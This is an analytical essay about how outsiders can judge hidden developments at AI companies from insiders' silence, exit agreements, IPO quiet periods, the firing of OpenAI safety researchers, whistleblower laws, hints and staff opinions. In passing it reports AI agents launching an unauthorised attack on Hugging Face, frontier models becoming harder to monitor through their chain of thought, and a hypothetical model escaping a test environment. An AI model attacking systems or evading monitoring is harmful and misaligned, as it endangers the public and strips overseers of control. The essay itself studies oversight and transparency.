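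Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left in April 2024. His stake was worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was around 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to mention the agreement, while nearly everyone else who had seen it had promised not to. The terms had stayed secret for years largely because the people who knew about them had to risk their shares to reveal them.

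On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature made it harder to accept that he had not known, though a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI had given people only seven days to sign a long and complicated agreement.

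Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them either. Even if Altman was right that the company had never taken anyone's shares, the threat could have worked, because people who believed it kept quiet.

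The release allows a rough test of whether the agreements had been hiding a frightening discovery. If they had, some of the people who knew about it might have spoken in the following weeks, but most of what came out was criticism. On June 4, 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, described it as calling for a way for employees to act if frontier labs are endangering safety. The signers asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

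The letter named no hidden incident, and Platformer titled its article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The whistleblowers may have had nothing more to tell. But OpenAI had lifted only the ban on criticism, and they still owed the company confidentiality. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the agreements had suppressed opinions, but much weaker evidence that they had suppressed no facts. That month, Kokotajlo disclosed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, a previously hidden breach of procedure.

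### Asking who is free to speak

Outsiders then tried to find out who was still bound. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where Kokotajlo had written about his refusal, compiled a list of former OpenAI employees who had said publicly whether they could criticise the company. They called these statements canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Some internet companies similarly make regular announcements that they have received no secret government orders. If the announcements stop, readers can infer that the company may have received one.

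Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement only to avoid losing his vested shares, and that the company had since released him from it. This helped outsiders, who could then give more weight to anything he said in OpenAI's favour and a little more to what he left unsaid.

A missing answer was still ambiguous, because some people who were free to speak may have hoped to work with OpenAI again, and others may have disliked being drawn into a campaign. Suppose 100 former employees hear the question and 30 of them are still bound. If none of the 30 answer, and neither do 56 of the 70 who are free, then 30 of the 86 silent people are bound. The chance that a silent person is bound rises only from 30 to 35 percent. The internet companies' method works better because they have made the same statement many times before it disappears, whereas a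 former employee who has never said she is free has no statement to withdraw.

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar secret agreements. Within days Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company had begun removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. Before these disclosures, outsiders could not tell from silence alone whether Anthropic's former staff had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

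### What current agreements restrict

Anthropic wrote the new position into its safety policy later in 2024. The policy bars any non-disparagement clause that would stop a person from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Consistent with this promise, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh both criticised the company publicly soon after leaving, and its chief executive said he mostly agreed with Coxon. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and published its whistleblowing policy. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its policy in full.

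Outsiders know much less about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Reporters have described DeepMind contracts that limit where people may work next, which is different from limiting what they may say. Outsiders can't tell from a former xAI engineer's silence whether she is free to talk.

A non-disparagement agreement restricts opinions, while a confidentiality agreement restricts information. If Ana saw in the logs that a model had escaped, a confidentiality agreement would stop her from describing them. If Ben read the company's public reports and decided that his manager underestimated the danger, he could still publish his argument, unless he had also signed a non-disparagement agreement. When a company has only confidentiality agreements, outsiders can expect to hear from people like Ben, so the absence of any criticism is mildly reassuring about what insiders think, but it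 is little evidence of what people like Ana have seen. Nearly every employer has some kind of confidentiality agreement, so having one is no sign of trouble.

A company may also have a policy of never confirming or denying rumours. In the best-known example, the CIA refused in 1975 to confirm or deny that it had records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Such a policy covers the organisation's own statements, so it doesn't stop a former employee from speaking. It also conceals which rumours are true only if the organisation applies it to false ones too. If a company denies nine out of ten false rumours and refuses to comment on every true one, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the rumour. If it refuses to comment on every rumour, true or false, the ratio is 1, but it has to leave embarrassing falsehoods uncorrected. AI companies are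 seldom that consistent. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets on Coxon's warning, yet in 2023 its spokesperson denied that researchers' concerns had led to Altman's removal. A "no comment" from such a company is some evidence that a rumour is true, but to judge how much, outsiders need to know what sort of rumour the company usually denies.

### The quiet period around a stock listing

American law gave AI companies another innocent reason to keep quiet in 2026. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it may not offer the shares before it files the registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an enthusiastic interview can count. After filing, and until the registration takes effect, the company generally has to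 make written offers through a prospectus, the official description of the business and its risks. If it says too much elsewhere, the SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

Google's founders ran into this problem in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with them shortly before the company went public. Google had to add the interview to its prospectus.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its October 26 filing shows how little the law can allow a company to say. Anthropic gave the type of share, the exchange and the symbol, ANT, and said it had not yet decided the number of shares or the price. The rest was legal warnings and the addresses of two banks. A securities lawyer would have expected almost exactly these words, though a reader who didn't know the law might wonder why a company with so much to say about AI had suddenly said so little.

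Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Dealers must usually provide the prospectus for 25 days, and lawyers tend to recommend caution until that period ends, which is about mid-December for Anthropic. OpenAI was preparing for a listing in August, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), but Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to reach the market first. The limits on publicity apply before a company files, so OpenAI's lawyers have had reason to review its public statements too.

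The quiet period doesn't explain every silence, however. Companies may keep publishing ordinary facts about their business, and the rules don't forbid them to discuss safety. Anthropic, for example, had announced the delay to its newest model and published its loss curve within weeks of its first day of trading. The quiet period is therefore a good explanation when an executive won't forecast revenue or describe the next product, but a poor one when a company won't say whether a model has broken out of a test environment. It also hardly applies to former employees, who don't speak for the company.

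A prospectus can make silence more informative. Investors can sue if it leaves out a fact that would have mattered to them, so a company takes a legal risk if it hides a serious incident there. But the company may describe the risks it does disclose in very mild language. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Outsiders can therefore be somewhat reassured if a prospectus reports no serious incident, but its calm tone should reassure them very little. The law protects people who might lose money on the shares, and an engineer's fear about the models of 2028 may not count as a fact they needed to know.

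If Anthropic lists, its staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An employee with $5 million in shares could sell $500,000 worth, but the other $4.5 million would still depend on a price that her own public warning might bring down. Nearly everyone in her position would want to sell something, so outsiders can infer nothing about the models from such sales. Once the remaining restrictions end, a former employee can sell on the exchange without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, so the company loses one form of leverage that OpenAI had in 2024.

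### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A company can also discourage people from talking by dismissing someone who has. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to carry out an independent review.

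OpenAI probably fired the three safety researchers between September 28 and October 1. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on Thursday, October 1, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* carried a company statement the same day. The researchers wrote on October 8 that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and the company used the same words on October 9, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, can be misread as dating the dismissals to October 9, because it begins with OpenAI saying "on Friday", October 9, that it had fired them. Anyone who uses that date will place the dismissals a day after the researchers' open letter, and may conclude that OpenAI fired them for writing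 it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". An internal memo praised their work and denied retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC. The company did not say publicly which rules they had broken or what information was involved.

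In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. Researchers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Korbak had been investigating why this worked less well in models like Astra. The three wrote that the story had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits, so they had no reason to leak it.

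Each of them also had a separate explanation. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him in person, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his outside work with directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and which she had asked IT to remove. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

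According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company's suspicion is easier to understand given that it couldn't check what the three had shared in the deleted messages. But people who work on security often use this setting out of habit, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

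The two accounts partly overlap. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was part of the complaint. The researchers agree that they shared material with outsiders but say none of it was confidential. Much of the dispute may therefore be about what counted as sensitive during an investigation for which, according to the researchers, "internal policies were being developed in real time". Without the documents, people outside the dispute have no good way to tell who is right.

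Readers should also be careful about treating the dismissals as a sign of a hidden danger. A company would dismiss people for mishandling information whether the information was frightening or merely useful to a competitor. OpenAI had given a similar reason in April 2024 for dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz recounts, OpenAI's main complaint was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, but the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. Both cases could be read as retaliation or as a company enforcing its rules, and OpenAI would make the same official statement either way.

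### Did the dismissals silence anyone?

Korbak and colleagues also claimed that the firings and the rumours about them were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because employees who don't know what they did wrong can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, and the cautious ones will avoid them all. "Everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is," the letter argued. It asked the company to publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help whichever account of the firings is right.

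The company had just dismissed the three, so they are not neutral witnesses to the mood inside it, though they presumably still had friends there. Any chilling effect seems to have been incomplete, since insiders at both OpenAI and Anthropic were still talking to Axios in November. They spoke anonymously, so the dismissals may have discouraged people only from speaking under their own names. Outsiders can't check what an anonymous source was in a position to know.

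An absence of public warnings can mislead outsiders, as a case from before the dismissals shows. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of the House described this exchange, citing the New York Times, in an October 29 letter to Altman that Constantin reported. They added that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated August 31, had not mentioned the warnings. What OpenAI's staff said publicly that spring would have given an outsider no reason to worry about its testing, although at least two employees were rightly worried.

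The letter on monitorability also shows how careful insiders who are free to give opinions but still owe confidentiality rely on public statements. To support their claim that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Korbak and colleagues quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had publicly called the readability of models' reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Korbak had studied the problem from the inside and very probably knew more than the quotation reveals.

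### What whistleblower laws protect

An employee who knows a hidden fact has more legal options than she did in 2024, depending on where she works and whom she tells.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act |
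| The EU's AI Act and whistleblower directive, together since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The company, federal regulators and Congress |

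SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use a contract or policy to block such reports, or to punish the people who make them. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. But the law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

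SB 53 would probably protect Ana, who ran the tests, if she reported the escaped model to the attorney general. It probably wouldn't cover Ben's disagreement with his manager over public reports. It might not have covered Coxon either, because he worked on pretraining and not on managing risk. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so it might not cover Korbak's conversations with METR, even if his account is entirely accurate.

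The European rules cover more people. They also protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but European law may not help her much if her Californian employer finds out and dismisses her.

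The federal bill has sponsors from both parties in both houses. It would let a dismissed employee complain to the Department of Labor and then sue, and no contract could waive these rights. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, but a promise would protect employees much less than a law.

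Older federal rules also help in some cases. The SEC prohibits companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting to it, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had done so. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed, but the listing also gave them a large financial reason to keep quiet. The protection covers reports that a company misled investors, but not reports that a model is dangerous if no fraud is involved.

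Protected channels inform the authorities more than the public. California keeps reports under SB 53 out of public records, and the attorney general's anonymized annual summaries don't begin until 2027. Such laws can also make silence harder to interpret, since an employee who would once have called a newspaper may now report to the attorney general and say nothing publicly. Outsiders then hear less, but for most purposes this is better because a regulator can demand the test records.

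### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can find hidden facts without an employee having to risk her job. Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Korbak and colleagues, and Anthropic has begun a similar arrangement. Mowshowitz noted that, according to its prospectus, Anthropic will embed evaluators whether or not other companies do, while the rest of its plan for pacing AI development depends on other companies joining in.

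These arrangements are still mostly voluntary. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit what evaluators can see. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has some of the same reasons as an employee to keep quiet. METR, for example, had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

Evaluators could make their silence informative by answering the same few questions on a fixed schedule. Each quarter, for example, an evaluator could state whether the company had refused any request for access and whether the published report left out anything that would change a reader's view of the danger. Suppose an evaluator with no complaint gives reassuring answers on time in 95 percent of quarters, and one whom the company has stopped from reporting a serious problem does so in only 30 percent. If those answers don't appear on time, the likelihood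 ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.05, or 14, which raises a 10 percent suspicion of such a problem to 61 percent. By comparison, the silence of a threatened employee had a ratio of 0.98. The evaluator would not have to reveal trade secrets, but the contract would have to guarantee its right to answer and to stop answering.

Even full access to a company's models would leave much of what happens there hidden. An evaluator who had examined every system at OpenAI in November 2023 would have learned about Q*, but would probably have found nothing to explain Altman's dismissal, because the directors' complaints were about what he had told them.

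## Hints, guarded statements and the weight of insiders' opinions

Insiders who aren't allowed to reveal a secret can still hint at it. An engineer posts that the coming months will be exciting, or a chief executive admits to being nervous, and outsiders try to work out what prompted the remark. Speakers usually give up nothing by making such remarks. The remarks can still be informative, but how informative depends on what the speaker wants the audience to believe.

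### When cheap talk informs

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her, she will describe her ability honestly, and the company can believe her even though a false claim would be just as easy to make. If the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor her work, she will say she is able whether or not she is, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

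Most insiders don't want to mislead people badly, but they would like to impress them a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can communicate honestly only by being vague, and that less information is conveyed as the interests of speaker and audience diverge.

Suppose Ines, an AI researcher, knows how close her company is to a breakthrough, on a scale from 0 to 100 where every number is equally likely. Her followers want to guess the number correctly. She wants them to guess 5 points too high, because she is proud of her team and owns shares. If she posted exact numbers, she would add 5, her followers would learn to subtract 5, she would add 10, and soon they could learn nothing from her numbers. But she can still give them some credible information by choosing among three vague messages.

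| True number | Ines posts | Followers guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | "Lots of work to do" | 7 |
| 13 to 47 | "Good progress" | 30 |
| 47 to 100 | "Big things coming" | 73 |

If the true number is 40, Ines would like her followers to guess 45. "Good progress" leads them to guess 30, which is 15 too low for her taste, and "Big things coming" leads them to 73, which is 28 too high. She therefore posts the honest message. In this version of the model, if she wants to exaggerate by b points, the number of different messages that can work, N, has to satisfy

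2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 100

With b at 5, the limit is three messages. With b at 20, the limit is two, and the dividing line falls at 10, so she posts "Big things coming" 90 percent of the time. Once b reaches 25, her followers learn nothing from her posts. So a reader who takes a vague hint to mean something precise, such as a particular model or date, has usually supplied that meaning himself.

Farrell and Rabin write that sensible listeners start from the ordinary meaning of cheap talk and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, so an insider's remark may deserve somewhat more trust than her incentives suggest.

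### What a company gains from a hint

An AI company that seems close to a breakthrough can sell its shares for more and recruit people who want to be there when it happens. A company that seems careful also gains, because it may win the trust of regulators and of worried researchers, who are scarce and expensive. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks companies will try to keep worried staff because it is "good business" to be seen to care.

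A warning can serve both purposes because it implies that the product is powerful and that its maker is responsible. When Amodei published a long essay on the risks of AI in January 2026, Quartz described it as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

Speaking to two audiences at once can also make a company more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how this can happen when the speaker is tempted to lie to them in opposite directions. Suppose a company's new model is either powerful or ordinary. If people believe it is powerful, investors provide an extra $3 billion whatever the truth, but regulators impose strict rules. The rules would cost the company $2 billion if the model really is powerful, and $4 billion if it is ordinary, because the company would earn less from it and have to delay other products. In private, the company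 would always tell investors that the model is powerful and regulators that it is ordinary. In public, calling the model powerful gains the company $1 billion if that is true and loses it $1 billion if it isn't, so people can believe its announcement.

This only works if regulation hurts the company. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies want rules that would favour them over smaller rivals. If the critics are right, a company would make a frightening claim whether or not it was true, because the claim would please investors and bring in welcome rules. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. According to Curi, staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers, which suggests that its executives had expected regulation to hurt it. But people close to the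 companies also told her that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and are trying to shape it in their favour.

### The rumours of January 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. Over the next few weeks its employees posted teasers about their progress, and Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

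In mid-January an AI writer who goes by Gwern Branwen offered an explanation for why OpenAI's staff had become "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) quotes it at length. Branwen argued that the new reasoning models could produce training data for their successors, so each generation could help to make a better one. Branwen suggested that OpenAI might have crossed the threshold to recursive self-improvement, and that o4 or o5 would be able to automate the rest of AI research. Other people went further and spread a rumour on X that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret.

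The staff's excitement was weak evidence of a secret breakthrough, because o3's test scores, which OpenAI had published, were enough to make the people who built it euphoric. If staff would post like this 90 percent of the time after such a breakthrough and 60 percent of the time after building only o3, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. A reader who gave the breakthrough a 2 percent chance should then have raised it to 3 percent.

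On January 20, Altman replied on X: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He told fans to cut their expectations by "100x". A few days earlier Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, had complained of "vague AI hype" and written that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

Their denials deserved more weight than the teasers. Altman usually gained from seeming close to AGI, so he was more believable when he said he didn't have it. He may have wanted to keep fans from being disappointed by the next release, but he would hardly have needed to if it had been AGI. His denials were also specific enough that events could soon prove them wrong.

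| Claim in January 2025 | What happened over the following year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has secretly built AGI | It released o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. Both were clear advances, but Altman said GPT-5 still lacked something important for AGI |
| o4 or o5 will automate AI research | It released a small version of o4 in April. In October it set March 2028 as its target for a fully automated AI researcher |
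| AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 (Altman's prediction) | It released a web-browsing agent in January and a coding agent in May. Programmers took to coding agents quickly, while agents for other work often failed |

OpenAI did have a secret that year. In July it announced that an unreleased model had solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad to earn a gold medal. The announcement came within days of the contest, so outsiders would have gained very little from six months of studying employees' posts.

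Branwen was right about the direction. Reasoning models kept improving, and AI began to speed up its own development. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, about eighteen months after Branwen's post. OpenAI declared the start of "the AGI era" the same month. People who dismissed the idea as hype in January 2025 were more wrong than Branwen, but anyone who kept expecting the next model to complete the process would have been wrong several times.

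### A hint that held up

On September 6, 2026, two days before Coxon's resignation, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted a more informative remark by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

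A reader might have taken this as a hint that OpenAI was already building something stronger and its leaders were preparing to change course, and would have been right on both counts. OpenAI had been secretly training a new model for nine days, and disclosed it two days later. On September 12, Altman publicly backed a slower pace. At the end of November, Anthropic held back its newest model for six weeks.

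The first guess was easy, because a frontier company nearly always has a stronger model on the way. The second was harder, though there were public clues. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised attacks. Unlike most forecasters, Pachocki could also help make his own prediction come true. A senior insider's view of what his company ought to do is reasonable evidence of what the company will do, but less reliable evidence of what its models can do.

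### Hubinger's estimate and Marks's claim

By September 2026, outsiders had less need to interpret hints because insiders were saying alarming things openly. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning, he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

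TNW was right to call Hubinger's 10 percent a personal estimate. Machine-learning researchers typically gave the same figure in 2022 for a catastrophe from losing control of AI, but that question had no deadline. Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming because he gave 10 percent or more for the next ten years alone. Insiders had given estimates this high before, though. A year earlier, in September 2025, Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. A model from the summer of 2026 therefore cannot be what first convinced people at Anthropic that the danger was this large.

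Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closer to revealing a hidden fact. As head of alignment science, he would know if Anthropic had a plan. Outsiders might have supposed that it had an unpublished one, and his remark makes that much less likely. The remark is also easier to believe because it runs against the company's interest in seeming careful.

His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". VandeHei and Allen considered the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but Marks's claim could be tested with an anonymous staff survey. If he is right, senior people might worry more because they see more secret results, or because they joined earlier. Suppose Anthropic has 100 early recruits, of whom 80 percent are worried and 60 have become senior, and 900 later recruits, of whom 40 percent are worried and 90 are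 senior. Suppose also that access to secret results has changed nobody's mind, and that within each group senior and junior staff are equally likely to be worried. Marks's claim would still be true, because 84 of the 150 senior people, or 56 percent, would be worried, compared with 42 percent of the junior ones.

A good survey would therefore ask people when they joined and how worried they were at the time. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed could run such a survey without publishing names.

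### The July letter

Coxon and Amodei had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from employees of frontier AI companies. It had 1,171 signatures on July 29 and more than 1,300 by early September. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment.

CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* made the letter sound stronger than it was. The signers asked the American government to work with other countries on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, so someone who thought a slowdown was still premature could have signed.

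The letter did include one sentence about what insiders believed, which said the leading companies thought they "could be close to automating AI research". Outsiders learned more from the comments that some signers added. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google evaluating what AI models can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Someone with well-calibrated forecasts would sometimes be surprised by slow progress and sometimes by fast progress. If people like Chan are always surprised by how fast AI moves, their earlier forecasts were too slow, whereas critics who accuse insiders of hype would expect those forecasts to be too fast. But fewer than 80 people left comments, and those who had been surprised may have been the most eager to write one.

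The letter's 1,300 signers are a large group but a minority of the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 7,500 employees that summer, so even if every signer had worked at one of those two companies, only about one in six of their employees would have signed. Those who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed, because many may not have seen the letter or may avoid petitions.

The signers had not reached their views independently. They read the same papers and talk to one another. Suppose n people each estimate how fast AI will advance, and the errors of any two of them have an average correlation of r. Averaging their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

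n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of just 0.1, 1,300 people are equivalent to about ten independent experts. That many are well worth listening to, but another thousand signatures would add almost nothing.

### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of rival companies publicly agreed with an essay by Amodei within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

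Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down, an idea he thought had made little sense in 2023. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which everyone knew about. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. The other was the faster progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He could see this inside Anthropic in a way that outsiders could not, though they later got part of the evidence from METR's assessment in October and the company's chart of unreleased models in December. So his call for a slowdown did point to something hidden, but he was open about what it was.

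The other three added less. All were answering one essay, in a week when Congress and the press were demanding a response. Altman had already supported pacing in July, according to CBS News. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but had not joined the industry's more recent appeals, so his support was a little more surprising. But his company was behind, and a slower race would give it time to catch up. The executives may also have been passing on their employees' views. Curi describes researchers with enough leverage to change company policy, and reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. If a chief executive calls for a slowdown partly to keep his researchers, his call is not independent evidence of the danger.

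Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But Nolan had reported three days earlier that the listing was already slipping towards the following year, so forgoing a 2026 listing does little to back up what Altman said about safety.

David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is too strict, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that some technology leaders also objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure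 safety by themselves. But Sacks was right to look for actions, and Anthropic has taken some. It committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei described other voluntary steps in his November essay. Its six-week delay was a real sacrifice for a company that had just sold shares, even though it kept using the model internally.

### Whether insiders judge better

These people mostly offered judgements about facts that are largely public, and none of them described a secret accident. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust those judgements.

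VandeHei and Allen argue for taking insiders' opinions seriously. Over several months they spoke to dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked". VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore these people, because they see models that the public hasn't seen. Insiders also have practical experience that is hard to get from reading. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Someone who has spent years trying such methods knows how often they fail, because they have also seen the failures that nobody wrote up.

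The main objection is that AI companies don't employ a random sample of researchers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and people who thought AI was harmless had less reason to follow them. If 60 percent of a company's recruits already believe AI could kill everyone, outsiders will find many worried insiders there whatever the results of its experiments.

Departures can have the opposite effect, making a company's staff less worried on average even if nobody changes their mind. Alberto divides AI researchers into those who build AI because they fear what would happen without them and those who love the work, and expects the first group to leave. Suppose a company starts with 100 of each, hires nobody, and loses 20 percent of the worried and 10 percent of the enthusiasts each year. After three years, 51 worried people and 73 enthusiasts remain, so the worried share has fallen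 from 50 to 41 percent. An outsider who surveyed the company at the beginning and the end might conclude that the staff had seen something reassuring. Alberto also predicts that the enthusiasts will eventually quit, once AI development no longer requires them, but there is little sign of that yet.

Pay also affects what people believe. An employee with millions of dollars in shares has a motive to believe that her company will succeed and that nobody needs to stop it. This bias should make insiders too calm about the danger and too confident about progress, so their fear is more persuasive and their predictions of rapid progress are less so. Employees who eat lunch together can also talk one another into a view, as Cal Newport's story of the over-confident OpenAI engineer in 2023 suggests.

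These biases don't all point in one direction, and adding them up in the abstract won't settle how much to trust insiders. It is more useful to compare insiders' opinions and predictions with other people's.

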